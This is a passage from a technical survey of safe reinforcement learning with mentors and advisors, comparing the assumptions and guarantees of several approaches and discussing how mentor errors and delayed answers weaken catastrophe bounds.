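| Kosoy | Advisor who never enters a trap | The truth is among N hypotheses; finitely many states | Regret and delegations |
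| Plaut and colleagues, survival only | Mentor | Learnable policy class; similar inputs have similar risks | Added chance of catastrophe; questions |
| Plaut and colleagues, with reward | Mentor | The same, and similar states lead to similar next states | Lost reward; questions |
| Liaw and Plaut | Safe option of abstaining | Independent inputs; reward changes gradually | Regret |
| Wendl and colleagues | Safe fallback policy | Reliable uncertainty estimates; resets | Expected cost per episode; regret |

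Instead of assuming similarity, we can assume that the learner's list of models includes the true one. Cohen and colleagues' proof that their learner rarely drops the true model of the mentor also works for models of the world. Suppose α is low enough that the learner has at most a 0.1% chance of ever dropping the true world model. If the learner also refuses every action that any remaining model gives more than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the risks over a million rounds add at most another 0.1%. The total chance of catastrophe is then at most 0.2%, provided that refusing is itself safe.

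This argument doesn't limit how often the learner refuses, and a single pessimistic model can block a useful action. Plaut and colleagues avoid such Bayesian methods because the list has to contain the truth or something close to it, and because the weights are usually too hard to compute. Cohen and Hutter's agent has both limitations.

### When the mentor errs or answers late

The survival guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe each round, even a learner that copies every decision has only a 37% chance of surviving a million rounds. Measuring regret as the difference between the two chances of survival can also understate a large failure. If the mentor has a 1% chance of surviving and the learner has none, the regret is only 0.01. In the conference version of their work, Plaut and colleagues compare the logarithms of the two chances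 instead, which makes this regret infinite. They consider a mentor who is nearly always safe essential for high-stakes uses, and suggest that it may be better not to deploy the system where no such mentor exists.

The learner can increase the harm from a mentor's occasional mistake by copying it. In the dose-limit example, each interval handles 50 doses before it splits. If the mentor's answer for the first dose carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and the learner copies it for the other 49, the total risk rises to about 39%. After the split, the half that contains the original dose keeps the wrong answer. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the mentor follows a fixed policy and that copying the mentor's answers in similar cases is nearly as safe as asking again.

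Kosoy's learner is vulnerable in a different way, because it treats everything the advisor does as proof of safety. If a tired doctor prescribes a dangerous dose and the patient happens to survive, the learner eliminates every hypothesis under which that dose is a trap. It may then give the same dose without delegating.

Late answers cause a separate problem, since the mentor-based proofs assume that the answer arrives before the learner acts. A prescription can often wait for an hour, but a race car that makes 60 decisions a second can't stop for advice. Waiting can also be dangerous. If each of the 100,000 questions in the dose-limit example involves a delay with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the delays add nearly 10 percentage points to the total chance of catastrophe, about ten times what the theorem allows for the learner's errors. A system with a slow mentor therefore needs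 a safe way to wait, such as a tested fallback policy, and the operator must include the risk of waiting in the total.
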